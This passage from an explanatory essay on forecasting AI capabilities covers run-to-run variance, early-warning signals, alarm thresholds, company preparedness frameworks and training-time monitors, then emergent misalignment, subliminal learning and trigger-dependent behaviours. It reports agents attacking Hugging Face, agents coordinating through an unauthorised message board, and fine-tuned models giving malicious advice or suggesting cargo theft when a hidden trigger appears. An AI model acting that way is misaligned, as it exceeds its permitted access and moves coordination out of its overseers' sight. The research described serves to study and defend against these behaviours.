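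Those odds are hard to measure from a few runs. With ten runs of the small model, there is a 35 per cent chance that none succeeds, and the developer might conclude that the skill is out of reach. The developer could also easily see two successes out of ten at the small size and three out of ten at the medium one, and the same calculation would then predict 42 per cent for the large model instead of 80. With 200 runs of each size, as in the addition experiment, the standard error at the medium size falls from 15 percentage points to about 3.5.

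If successful runs score 90 per cent and failed ones 5, the useful forecast for the large model is an 80 per cent chance of a score near 90 and a 20 per cent chance of one near 5. The average score of 73 would be a poor substitute for these odds because it matches neither outcome, and the same problem arises in any system with two regimes.

### Whether larger models vary less

In the Pythia and Qwen experiments, larger models succeeded more reliably. This pattern has several exceptions, so variation between runs may still matter for the biggest models.

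Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The three-layer networks all applied the rules inconsistently and scored around 70 per cent on sentences where the two rules differ. With six layers, most training runs scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Adding layers made each run more systematic and increased the differences between runs.

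In a counting task, the share of successful runs fell over part of the range as the networks got wider, then rose again. The successful runs kept improving throughout. Where the share fell, average accuracy alone would have made wider networks look worse at counting, because it combines how many networks learned to count with how well those networks counted.

The fine-tuned BERT models that Jordan studied are another exception, since the larger version varied far more between runs. Better settings may fix unstable fine-tuning, so this result is weaker evidence about pre-training than the grammar experiment.

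### Odds for the most advanced models

We don't know how far any of this applies to the most advanced models. The addition networks were small enough to train in a few hours. Baherwani and colleagues studied elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion weights, and they leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Training a leading model many times could settle the question but would cost too much.

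Larger size may plausibly remove the variation between repeated runs for old skills but leave it for skills at the edge of what a model can learn. In the worked example, one more step in size would raise the odds of the skill to 96 per cent, while a harder skill that lagged two sizes behind would have odds of only 40 per cent. The Pythia results fit this pattern. All ten runs with 160 million weights could continue the repeated numbers, but at around that size many runs still couldn't identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. No one has shown that the pattern continues to the largest models.

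A benchmark score can be predictable even when single skills vary between runs, because independent successes and failures largely average out, as they do for the loss in the quantization model. They don't average out when every question depends on one skill, as when the Qwen models had to learn the answer format before they could score on MMLU at all. A forecaster should therefore check whether a test has any single requirement that could make a whole run fail.

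Developers can also estimate some odds without repeating the large run. They can train many small models, or they can repeat only the later stages, which take less compute, from one base model, as McCoy and colleagues did. The second method misses the effects of chance during pre-training because every repeat starts from the same model, just as bacteria revived from a late sample share the mutations of that population.

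A released model can also have better odds of showing a skill than a single fine-tuning run, because the developer can choose among several runs. If each run has a 40 per cent chance of producing the skill, five independent runs give a 92 per cent chance that at least one has it. The developer has to test for the skill itself to find that run, since the usual test scores would not have identified the best of McCoy and colleagues' models. A developer can also respond to a failure by changing the data. More exam questions made all the smaller Qwen runs answer in the right format, but in the grammar experiment some runs learned the wrong rule even with the most favourable mixture of sentences.

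One large run cannot show whether odds of 40 per cent for a skill were right, because either outcome is consistent with them. Odds of 40 per cent for each of 50 skills are easier to check, since about 20 of the skills should appear. If 35 appeared, the odds may have been too low, or the skills may have depended on a common component, such as one attention pattern, and so appeared together. A forecast for many skills should therefore state which ones the forecaster expects to appear or fail to appear together.

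## Watching for a change as it approaches

A developer who can't predict when a model will acquire an ability may still notice that it is close to doing so. Ecologists and climate scientists have a similar problem with lakes and climates that change suddenly, and they have found warning signs that many different systems share. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the evidence.

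### Slower recovery near a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold at which a system shifts abruptly from one state to another, as when a clear lake turns murky. Shortly before the shift, the lake may look much as it always has. But it takes longer to recover from small disturbances, and a simple equation shows why. Let x be the state of the system, and suppose that it changes at the rate

dx/dt = γ(x − p)(x − q)

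where γ is positive and p is less than q. The system can rest at p or at q, because the rate is zero at both. If something pushes it slightly away from p, it returns, but if something pushes it above q, it runs away. For a small displacement ε from p, the equation becomes

dε/dt ≈ −γ(q − p)ε

The displacement therefore shrinks exponentially at the rate γ(q − p). If outside conditions slowly bring q closer to p, this rate falls smoothly and reaches zero when the two points meet. Scientists call this critical slowing down.

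In most natural systems, nobody can run regular experiments to measure recovery. But wind, rain and other accidents disturb these systems all the time, so the slowing also shows up in ordinary records. Suppose that someone measures the system at regular intervals, and let x(t) now be its distance from the resting state:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here a is the share of a displacement that remains after one interval, and it approaches 1 as recovery slows. It is also the correlation between one measurement and the next, called the autocorrelation. If the noise has variance σ², the variance V of x has to satisfy V = a²V + σ², so

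V = σ²/(1 − a²)

| a | Intervals until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The same disturbances produce larger swings because each one arrives before the effects of earlier ones have died away. In a fish population simulated by Scheffer and colleagues, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.90 under heavier harvesting, and the standard deviation grew almost sixfold. The formula accounts for a rise in standard deviation of only about 50 per cent, so the swings also depend on details that it leaves out.

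Some real systems show the same signs. An analysis of eight ancient abrupt climate changes found that autocorrelation had increased significantly before each one. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately caused a transition by adding top predators to a lake over three years, while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is better evidence than the climate records because the researchers knew the cause and had a second lake to compare, but it is only one transition.

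### Missed transitions and false alarms

Slowing down gives a warning only if the system approaches the threshold gradually. A rare shock can knock it into another state while the threshold is still far away. In 2010 Ditlevsen and Johnsen examined a detailed Greenland ice core for signs of an approaching threshold before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. They found none and concluded that random fluctuations had probably set off the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict.

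A fast change in outside conditions also comes without warning. Developers often make such changes themselves, for example when they switch to a new mix of data or start reinforcement learning. A record of the network's behaviour before the change would not show what was about to happen.

Even a real signal can be hard to detect. With n measurements, the standard error of a is roughly √((1 − a²)/n). For a = 0.7 and 50 measurements, that is 0.10, so an apparent rise to 0.8 could easily be chance. A training run can supply thousands of measurements, but a company's successive models supply only a handful.

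False alarms can occur when larger disturbances raise the variance without any change in how the system recovers. Another problem, which Boettiger and Hastings pointed out in 2012, is that researchers often choose old records because they end in a collapse. They simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance and found that the usual warning signs appeared too often in the records of these systems. A test that looks reliable on past collapses may therefore do worse when someone uses it to watch a system whose future is unknown.

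The rarity of transitions makes this worse. Suppose that 5 per cent of the observed systems are approaching a threshold, and that the signal appears in 80 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 systems, 40 would give a correct alarm and 95 a false one, so only about 30 per cent of the alarms would be right.

A more basic difficulty is that the theory describes a system that stays near a resting state while conditions slowly change, whereas a neural network in training keeps moving towards a lower loss. Developers also change the learning rate during the run, which alters the size of the random fluctuations. The variance of the loss could therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a new ability. It isn't clear that learning an ability is a tipping point in this sense, so researchers have mostly looked for signs specific to networks.

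### Progress inside a network before its scores change

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak and colleagues trained networks to tell whether the sum of a few particular bits in a long row was odd or even. The networks did no better than guessing for a long time, then quickly learned the task. Barak and colleagues showed that the updates slightly favoured the weights attached to the right bits, and that this advantage grew steadily while the loss and the error rate showed no improvement. Training had therefore not been a blind search, although the sudden improvement made it look like one.

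Nanda and colleagues found hidden progress on another task in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer to do addition in which the count returns to zero after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly, a pattern researchers call grokking.

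Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network and worked out that it represented numbers as waves of a few particular frequencies and used these to add. They then measured how well earlier checkpoints did when only those frequencies were kept. This measure began to improve before accuracy on new sums did. The network had been building the general method gradually, and its accuracy on new sums jumped while it was discarding the memorised answers.

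A quantity like this, which improves before the score does, is called a progress measure. Nanda and colleagues could define theirs only because they had a trained network to analyze, so nobody training the first such network could have used it as a warning. Attention patching has the same drawback because it uses a pattern from a checkpoint that already has the ability. Both techniques could help a developer who later trains a similar network, if that network learns the task in the same way.

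The developer also has to know which ability to look for. In Barak and colleagues' task, the researchers had chosen the relevant bits themselves. A large language model learns many things at once, and the changes in its weights aren't labeled by the ability they contribute to.

### Detecting a weak ability from outside

Other methods use only the network's outputs and try to measure an ability while it is still weak. A model that solves a programming problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that can detect such rare successes. The model keeps trying until r of its answers have passed a check by a program. If this takes K attempts, the success rate is about r/K.

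OpenAI's programming forecast for GPT-4 used only problems that all the small models had solved at least once. PassUntil can measure lower success rates because it sets no limit in advance on the number of attempts. The researchers usually stop after one or two successes to save computation, which makes each estimate rough. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent and the search stops at the first success, nine searches in ten will end between the 52nd and the 2,994th attempt, giving estimates from about 0.03 to 2 per cent. Averaging over many problems reduces this scatter, but dividing successes by attempts still tends to overestimate the rate when each search stops after only a few successes.

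The method works only on tasks where a guess has almost no chance of being right, which rules out multiple-choice questions. The forecaster must also know which ability to look for and have a way to check the answers. More precise measurement also does not guarantee that the trend will continue. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports the same researchers' hypothesis that abilities emerge when specialised circuits in the network activate at certain sizes. If so, a curve fitted to smaller models could miss the rise, however precise the measurements.

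The survey also describes a search for proxy tasks, which are simpler tests whose results correlate with a later ability. Researchers found that emergent abilities were harder to predict from these tests than other abilities, but still somewhat predictable. The forecaster again has to name an ability before choosing a proxy for it.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to bring the ability forward. If a model does no better than chance on a task when it sees a few examples in its prompt, fine-tuning it on many examples may raise its score. On GSM8K, the set of mathematics word problems, fine-tuning made the rise appear in weaker models, and the size of the shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. The researchers used this to make forecasts:

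1. Fine-tune several existing models on different amounts of data from the task.
2. For each amount, find how capable a model has to be before its score rises above chance.
3. Fit a curve to these points, which the researchers call an emergence law, and extend it to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

The third step matters because fine-tuning may have taught the models the skill instead of revealing it. By varying the amount of data, the researchers could estimate where the rise would come without fine-tuning. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to about four times more computation would have the ability. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 looked much further ahead, but fine-tuning can help where ordinary scores are still at chance. The forecaster still has to know which ability to look for, and also needs enough examples of it to train on.

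A rare behaviour can also escape testing when the model does not change. A developer might try 10,000 prompts before release, while users send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability p that the model responds to each test prompt with some unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these values. The researchers assume that, for the prompt with the highest p among n prompts, −ln p falls as a power law in n.

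Suppose, with made-up numbers, that −ln p is 12 for the worst of 100 prompts and 8 for the worst of 10,000, which would produce the behaviour about once in 3,000 attempts. The hundredfold increase in prompts has multiplied −ln p by two thirds. At the same rate, another hundredfold increase would bring it to 5.3, so the worst of a million prompts would produce the behaviour about once in 200 attempts.

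These forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts. They are sensitive to chance, because the line depends on only the ten highest values in the test set. The test prompts also have to resemble those that users will send, and someone has to name the behaviour beforehand so that p can be estimated.

### How much can change between two tests

Methods like these can give some warning that a model will gain a specific ability, but they cannot predict precisely when. Developers therefore also test a model repeatedly and act when a result reaches an alarm level. They have to set this level below the one that worries them, by a margin that depends on how much the model can improve before the next test.

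If an ability doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. The table gives this factor for three assumed doubling times.

| Time between tests | Doubles every 90 days | Doubles every 120 days | Doubles every 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 180 days | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

A model could be just under the alarm level at one test, so a developer has to allow for a whole interval of growth before the next. Putting safeguards in place takes further time, which we can call r. The test may also underestimate the model by some factor m, perhaps because the testers didn't find the best prompts. If L is the level at which the model would become dangerous without new safeguards, the alarm should be no higher than

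A = L/(m × 2^((t + r)/d))

Suppose that the developer measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work, and that the dangerous level is 40 hours. If the developer tests every 90 days and needs 30 days to respond, ability can grow for 120 days after a test that falls just short of the alarm level. With a doubling time of 120 days, the alarm must therefore be set at 20 hours. If test results could also be too low by a factor of 1.5, it must be set at about 13 hours. With the same test error and a doubling time of 60 days, it must be below 7 hours. A developer who relies on the average past rate will have too small a margin whenever progress speeds up.

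OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that allow a similar calculation for test scores. From March to October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Because a percentage can't keep doubling, the calculation uses the ratio of successes to failures. If the growth was steady, this ratio doubled about every 4.6 months for the shorter tasks and every 3.8 months for the longer ones. Three more months at the same rate would raise the share for the longer tasks from 35 to 48 per cent.

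The growth may come in steps when researchers switch to a new model, in which case most of it could happen between two tests. Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. The agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A margin based on the average could be too small for the kind of work that is improving fastest.

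### Intervals in company frameworks

Calendar time is a poor guide within a training run, so some developers have measured the interval between tests in computation. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* describes the first version of OpenAI's rules, which called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective computation doubled. Effective computation counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra arithmetic. Testers were to fine-tune the model for the dangerous capability first, which would make them less likely to underestimate that capability.

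*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this interval to the one Anthropic used at the time. It cited evidence that in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computation, and argued that a model's risks might change over a threefold increase or less.

GPT-3's addition scores suggest that even doubling the training computation can matter. All versions of the model trained on the same amount of text, so computation grew in proportion to the number of weights. On a smooth curve through the published scores, a model that got 1 per cent of three-digit sums right would get 9 per cent right with twice the computation and 28 per cent with four times as much. If the true curve was steeper somewhere between the published sizes, more of the rise could occur within a single doubling.

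Company rules also link testing to what a developer is about to do with a model. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies, found that they typically tested models before deployment, during training and after deployment. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Google DeepMind's policy that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the response plan.

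The timing matters most for abilities that are dangerous before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. A test at the end of training would come too late for a "Critical" model, so any warning has to come early enough in the run to put safeguards in place. A governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 does not meet this need, because its risk assessments apply to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

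### Evidence before and during a training run

In August 2026 OpenAI changed how it trained its most capable models. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale, and it began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

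The smaller runs can reveal problems with less computation, but the largest model may not behave like the small ones. OpenAI therefore also monitors models while they train. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as running the models it monitors.

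Monitoring shortens the delay from weeks to about an hour, but only for things the model does. A model may have an ability for weeks before any training task leads the model to use it, so monitoring can't replace a test that tries to bring the ability out.

OpenAI has also started to use safety cases, a practice from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI proposed that companies write one before starting reinforcement learning on a frontier model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review it, and any of them could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

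A safety case for a training run, unlike one for a finished machine, has to cover a model that nobody can examine yet. Its writers must either forecast the model's abilities or limit how far the run may go before the next review. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and saying they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

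By November OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own employees and release to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. That month OpenAI also signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors can get access to training checkpoints, among other things, but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

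An assessor who finds an ability in a late version of a model can test earlier checkpoints to find out when it appeared, which could improve the interval for the next run. But these reviews depend on the tests that people have thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had not captured and that occurred during internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures.

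### Using the loss to decide when to test

Developers can forecast a model's loss well, and doing so doesn't require anyone to name the approaching ability, as all the methods above do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use the loss to set common limits on development. He reports a loss (also called log-perplexity) on OpenAI's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The company saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the loss fell below 0.8, and a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76.

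Pachocki expects further abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says the company may not be testing for them. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a certain value until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a related proposal, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want companies to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability limit.

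There is less evidence that new abilities appear at particular values of the loss. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after OpenAI had built the models, and he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The loss also doesn't reflect abilities that come from later training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly through later training and step-by-step reasoning. An alarm based on the loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki accepts that reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, and he proposes combining perplexity with other measurements.

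Companies also use different training data and test text, which makes their figures hard to compare, and outsiders can't check values measured on OpenAI's private code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the comparison problem and that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date.

Spacing the limits would be difficult even within one company, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in ability. If the floor is 0.5, going from 0.99 to 0.91 removes 16 per cent of the loss above the floor, while going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27 per cent. If the floor is 0.6, the second step removes 44 per cent. If a developer tested at equal steps in loss, more would therefore change between tests as its models improved.

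## Behaviours that nobody listed in advance

A company that followed Pachocki's proposal would know when to test its models but not what to test for.

### Unpredictable and unprestatable outcomes

Someone watching a roulette wheel doesn't know which number will come up but can list all the numbers. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls such a process unpredictable. If nobody can list all the possible outcomes beforehand, he calls the process unprestatable.

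His main example is evolution, which produces new organs, habits and ways of life, and so new variables that affect survival. The width of a hole in a tree doesn't affect any bird's survival until some birds nest in holes. A biologist listing the relevant variables before then would have had no reason to include it. Citrate use in Lenski's bacteria was less of a surprise, because the citrate was in the flask from the first day and anyone could have listed it.

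Kauffman does not put today's AI in the same class as evolution. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that current systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable, meaning that their possible behaviours can be stated in advance. In one sense this is clearly true of a language model. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and a simple program could list them all given enough time. But a forecaster needs a list of kinds of behaviour, such as "gives harmful advice to people who did not ask for it", which a list of texts does not provide.

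### Two machines with the same list of variables

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) puts Kauffman's distinction into mathematical form. It starts with a system whose detailed states are all known. A coarse description is a partition, which sorts those states into groups. Two switches, for example, have four states. Recording only the left switch sorts them into two groups of two, and recording both separates all four.

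Even small systems have many partitions, or ways of grouping their states. Four states have 15 partitions, and the 16 states of four switches have about 10.5 billion. Someone who knows every detailed state can therefore still struggle to list the descriptions that might prove useful.

Palessandro calls a system formally prestatable if some procedure can generate a vocabulary of simple variables that people can combine, finitely many at a time, into every description they might need. The system is also dynamically prestatable if an algorithm can decide, for every variable in the vocabulary, whether it will ever become relevant.

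He constructs two imaginary machines to show that a system can meet the first condition without the second. Each has an endless row of bits, g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, and the forecaster wants to predict only g₀ over the next H steps. At each step the machine either copies one of the other bits into g₀ or sets g₀ to zero. The other bits never change. The forecaster therefore needs to know g₀ and every bit that the machine will copy within H steps. If H is 3 and the machine is about to copy g₂, then g₅, then g₂ again, the relevant variables are g₀, g₂ and g₅.

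The machines differ only in how they choose which bit to copy. The counting machine copies bits 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order. When H is 2, the forecaster first needs g₀, g₁ and g₂, and one step later needs g₀, g₂ and g₃. The variables the forecaster needs keep changing, but anyone can write down the whole sequence in advance.

The halting machine works through a numbered list of all computer programs. It runs each program n with the number n as its input, switching between programs so that every one gets a turn. When program n stops, the machine copies bit n, and at all other steps it sets g₀ to zero. Bit n therefore becomes relevant only if program n stops.

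Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. It follows that there is no general way to compute whether a given bit will ever matter. An observer who waits long enough will see each relevant bit appear, but cannot always be sure that a bit will never appear just because it hasn't yet.

### What the proof means for a finite system

Palessandro stresses that no strict obstacle of this kind exists for a finite deterministic system. A forecaster could follow such a system until it started repeating itself, and record every variable that had mattered. The undecidable magnetisation that Gu and colleagues found likewise requires an infinite Ising lattice.

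He adds that this search may be hopeless in practice. A machine that generated its bits with only 300 on-off switches could pass through up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states before repeating.

Polhill, Hare and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion about simulations of societies and ecosystems in *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems*. They argue that complexity makes prediction intractable (it takes too much computation) but not undecidable. But for systems that change their own rules and produce new kinds of parts, they consider prediction futile beyond the immediate short term.

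The halting machine is a poor model of a training run. Whether one of the machine's bits will *ever* matter is undecidable, but anyone can calculate which bits matter at a given step, and a training run ends after a fixed number of updates. Palessandro also gives the forecaster a complete vocabulary from the start, whereas people who forecast AI behaviour usually have trouble listing the possible behaviours. Polhill and colleagues' warning applies better to what happens after release, when users and other programs keep finding new uses for a model.

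### Emergent misalignment

Developers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that they did not intend, especially harmful ones. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, and it named leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner.

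In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, whose research group discovered emergent misalignment, describes two comparisons that helped isolate its cause. When the researchers removed the flaws from the code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code, for example for a class on computer security. The misalignment therefore depended on the model learning to give people flawed code without telling them, rather than just learning to write it.

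Other researchers have found the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after narrow fine-tuning on medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

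These percentages depend partly on how researchers measure them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different automated judges and cut-offs, and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. The share of its coherent answers that counted as misaligned was 5.88 per cent after training on unpopular tastes in art and entertainment, and 4.52 per cent after training on toilet humour. A rate of a few per cent may therefore be weak evidence that the bad examples in the data had an effect, but rates around 30 per cent are harder to dismiss.

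### What researchers expected beforehand

Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Boing Boing (2025), which quotes the team, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted them.

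This is better evidence than people's memories of what they had expected, because the respondents did not know which results were real. But they rated outcomes that someone else had written down, so while the survey suggests that they thought the result unlikely, it cannot show whether any of them would have listed it themselves. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the discoverers had started from a different question, with experiments that tested how well models understood their own workings.

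Researchers now have a partial explanation. Evans suggests that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays when it answers users. Human writing contains many characters who are bad in general, but hardly any who sabotage computer code and are otherwise kind. Playing a generally bad character may therefore be the easier way for the model to fit the fine-tuning examples.

This explanation helps forecasters extend the list, because before a model is fine-tuned they can ask what sort of person would write the training answers and what else that person would do. The same reasoning applies to another of the group's accidental findings. They trained models to answer with bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century, and some of the models began to write as if they lived then. One named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. But the effect appeared in some language models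 and not in others, and the researchers don't yet know why, so forecasters can use the explanation to decide what to look for but not to reliably estimate how likely it is.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a preference through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and the experiment works as follows:

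1. Tell a model, the teacher, to express a love of some animal, such as owls.
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of sequences of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on these numbers without showing it the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

In the case 80,000 Hours discusses, the student came to prefer owls about 60 per cent of the time. Evans says the effect was much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same base model. If the numbers contained an ordinary hint about owls, a model from another company should have picked it up too. He tentatively suggests that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and that training a closely related student to match those numbers also shifts its other preferences.

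Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on technical details. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are small matrices that training adjusts, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. The table shows how often a student mentioned wolves when asked about animals. The figure was 8.9 per cent before fine-tuning. All these students trained with an opening instruction that named the model as Qwen.

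| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with the same instruction | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Tested with no instruction | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest at a middle LoRA rank and vanished when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. When they replaced "Qwen" with "Claude" in the instruction for both training and testing, the figure for wolves at rank 32 rose to 74.4 per cent.

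Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. This fits the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains those results too. Listing a behaviour in advance also may not make it easy to predict. A forecaster who had heard of subliminal learning still could not have guessed that a preference for eagles would transfer and one for dolphins would not.

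### Behaviours that need a particular setting

Some behaviours escape notice because they appear only in circumstances that nobody thought to test. Evans's group fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included a poisonous ingredient. When someone asked the model how to make money quickly, it suggested freelance work, but when they asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships.

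Other behaviours arise only when several models interact. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Testing one agent at a time can't reveal such behaviour.

### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that forecasters can't work out an AI's behaviours from what its training rewards, and they use human evolution as their main example.

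Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an organism's genes. It gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, which helped them survive and have children in the conditions of the time. It did not give them a general wish to spread their genes. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives, which let them satisfy those desires without the results that selection had favoured. An observer who knew only what selection favours would have had little chance of predicting this.

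This is because many different sets of desires would have led to the same behaviour in the ancestral environment, and they lead to different behaviour only when new options appear. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, in the same way, many different drives could make a model score well during training, and the scores do not determine which drives it ends up with. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models illustrate a modest version of this point. They had almost equal scores on the usual test but behaved very differently where a shortcut failed.

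Critics reply that gradient training differs from natural selection. Selection acts on genomes, which guide the growth of a brain that then learns much of its behaviour during life. The feedback is also crude, because it is only the number of offspring each organism leaves. Gradient training directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour after every batch. Developers can also choose the data, test the model during training and correct the problems they find, whereas human evolution had no such oversight.

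In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment each time. Gradient training adjusted the weights directly, using detailed examples, but still produced behaviour far outside what those examples covered. More detailed feedback therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn only what its developers intended.

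But the misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. This supports the critics' point about correction, provided the developers have noticed the problem. Human evolution is also only one case, so it shows that a process can produce something very different from what it selects for, but not how often training will do so.

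### Testing more widely

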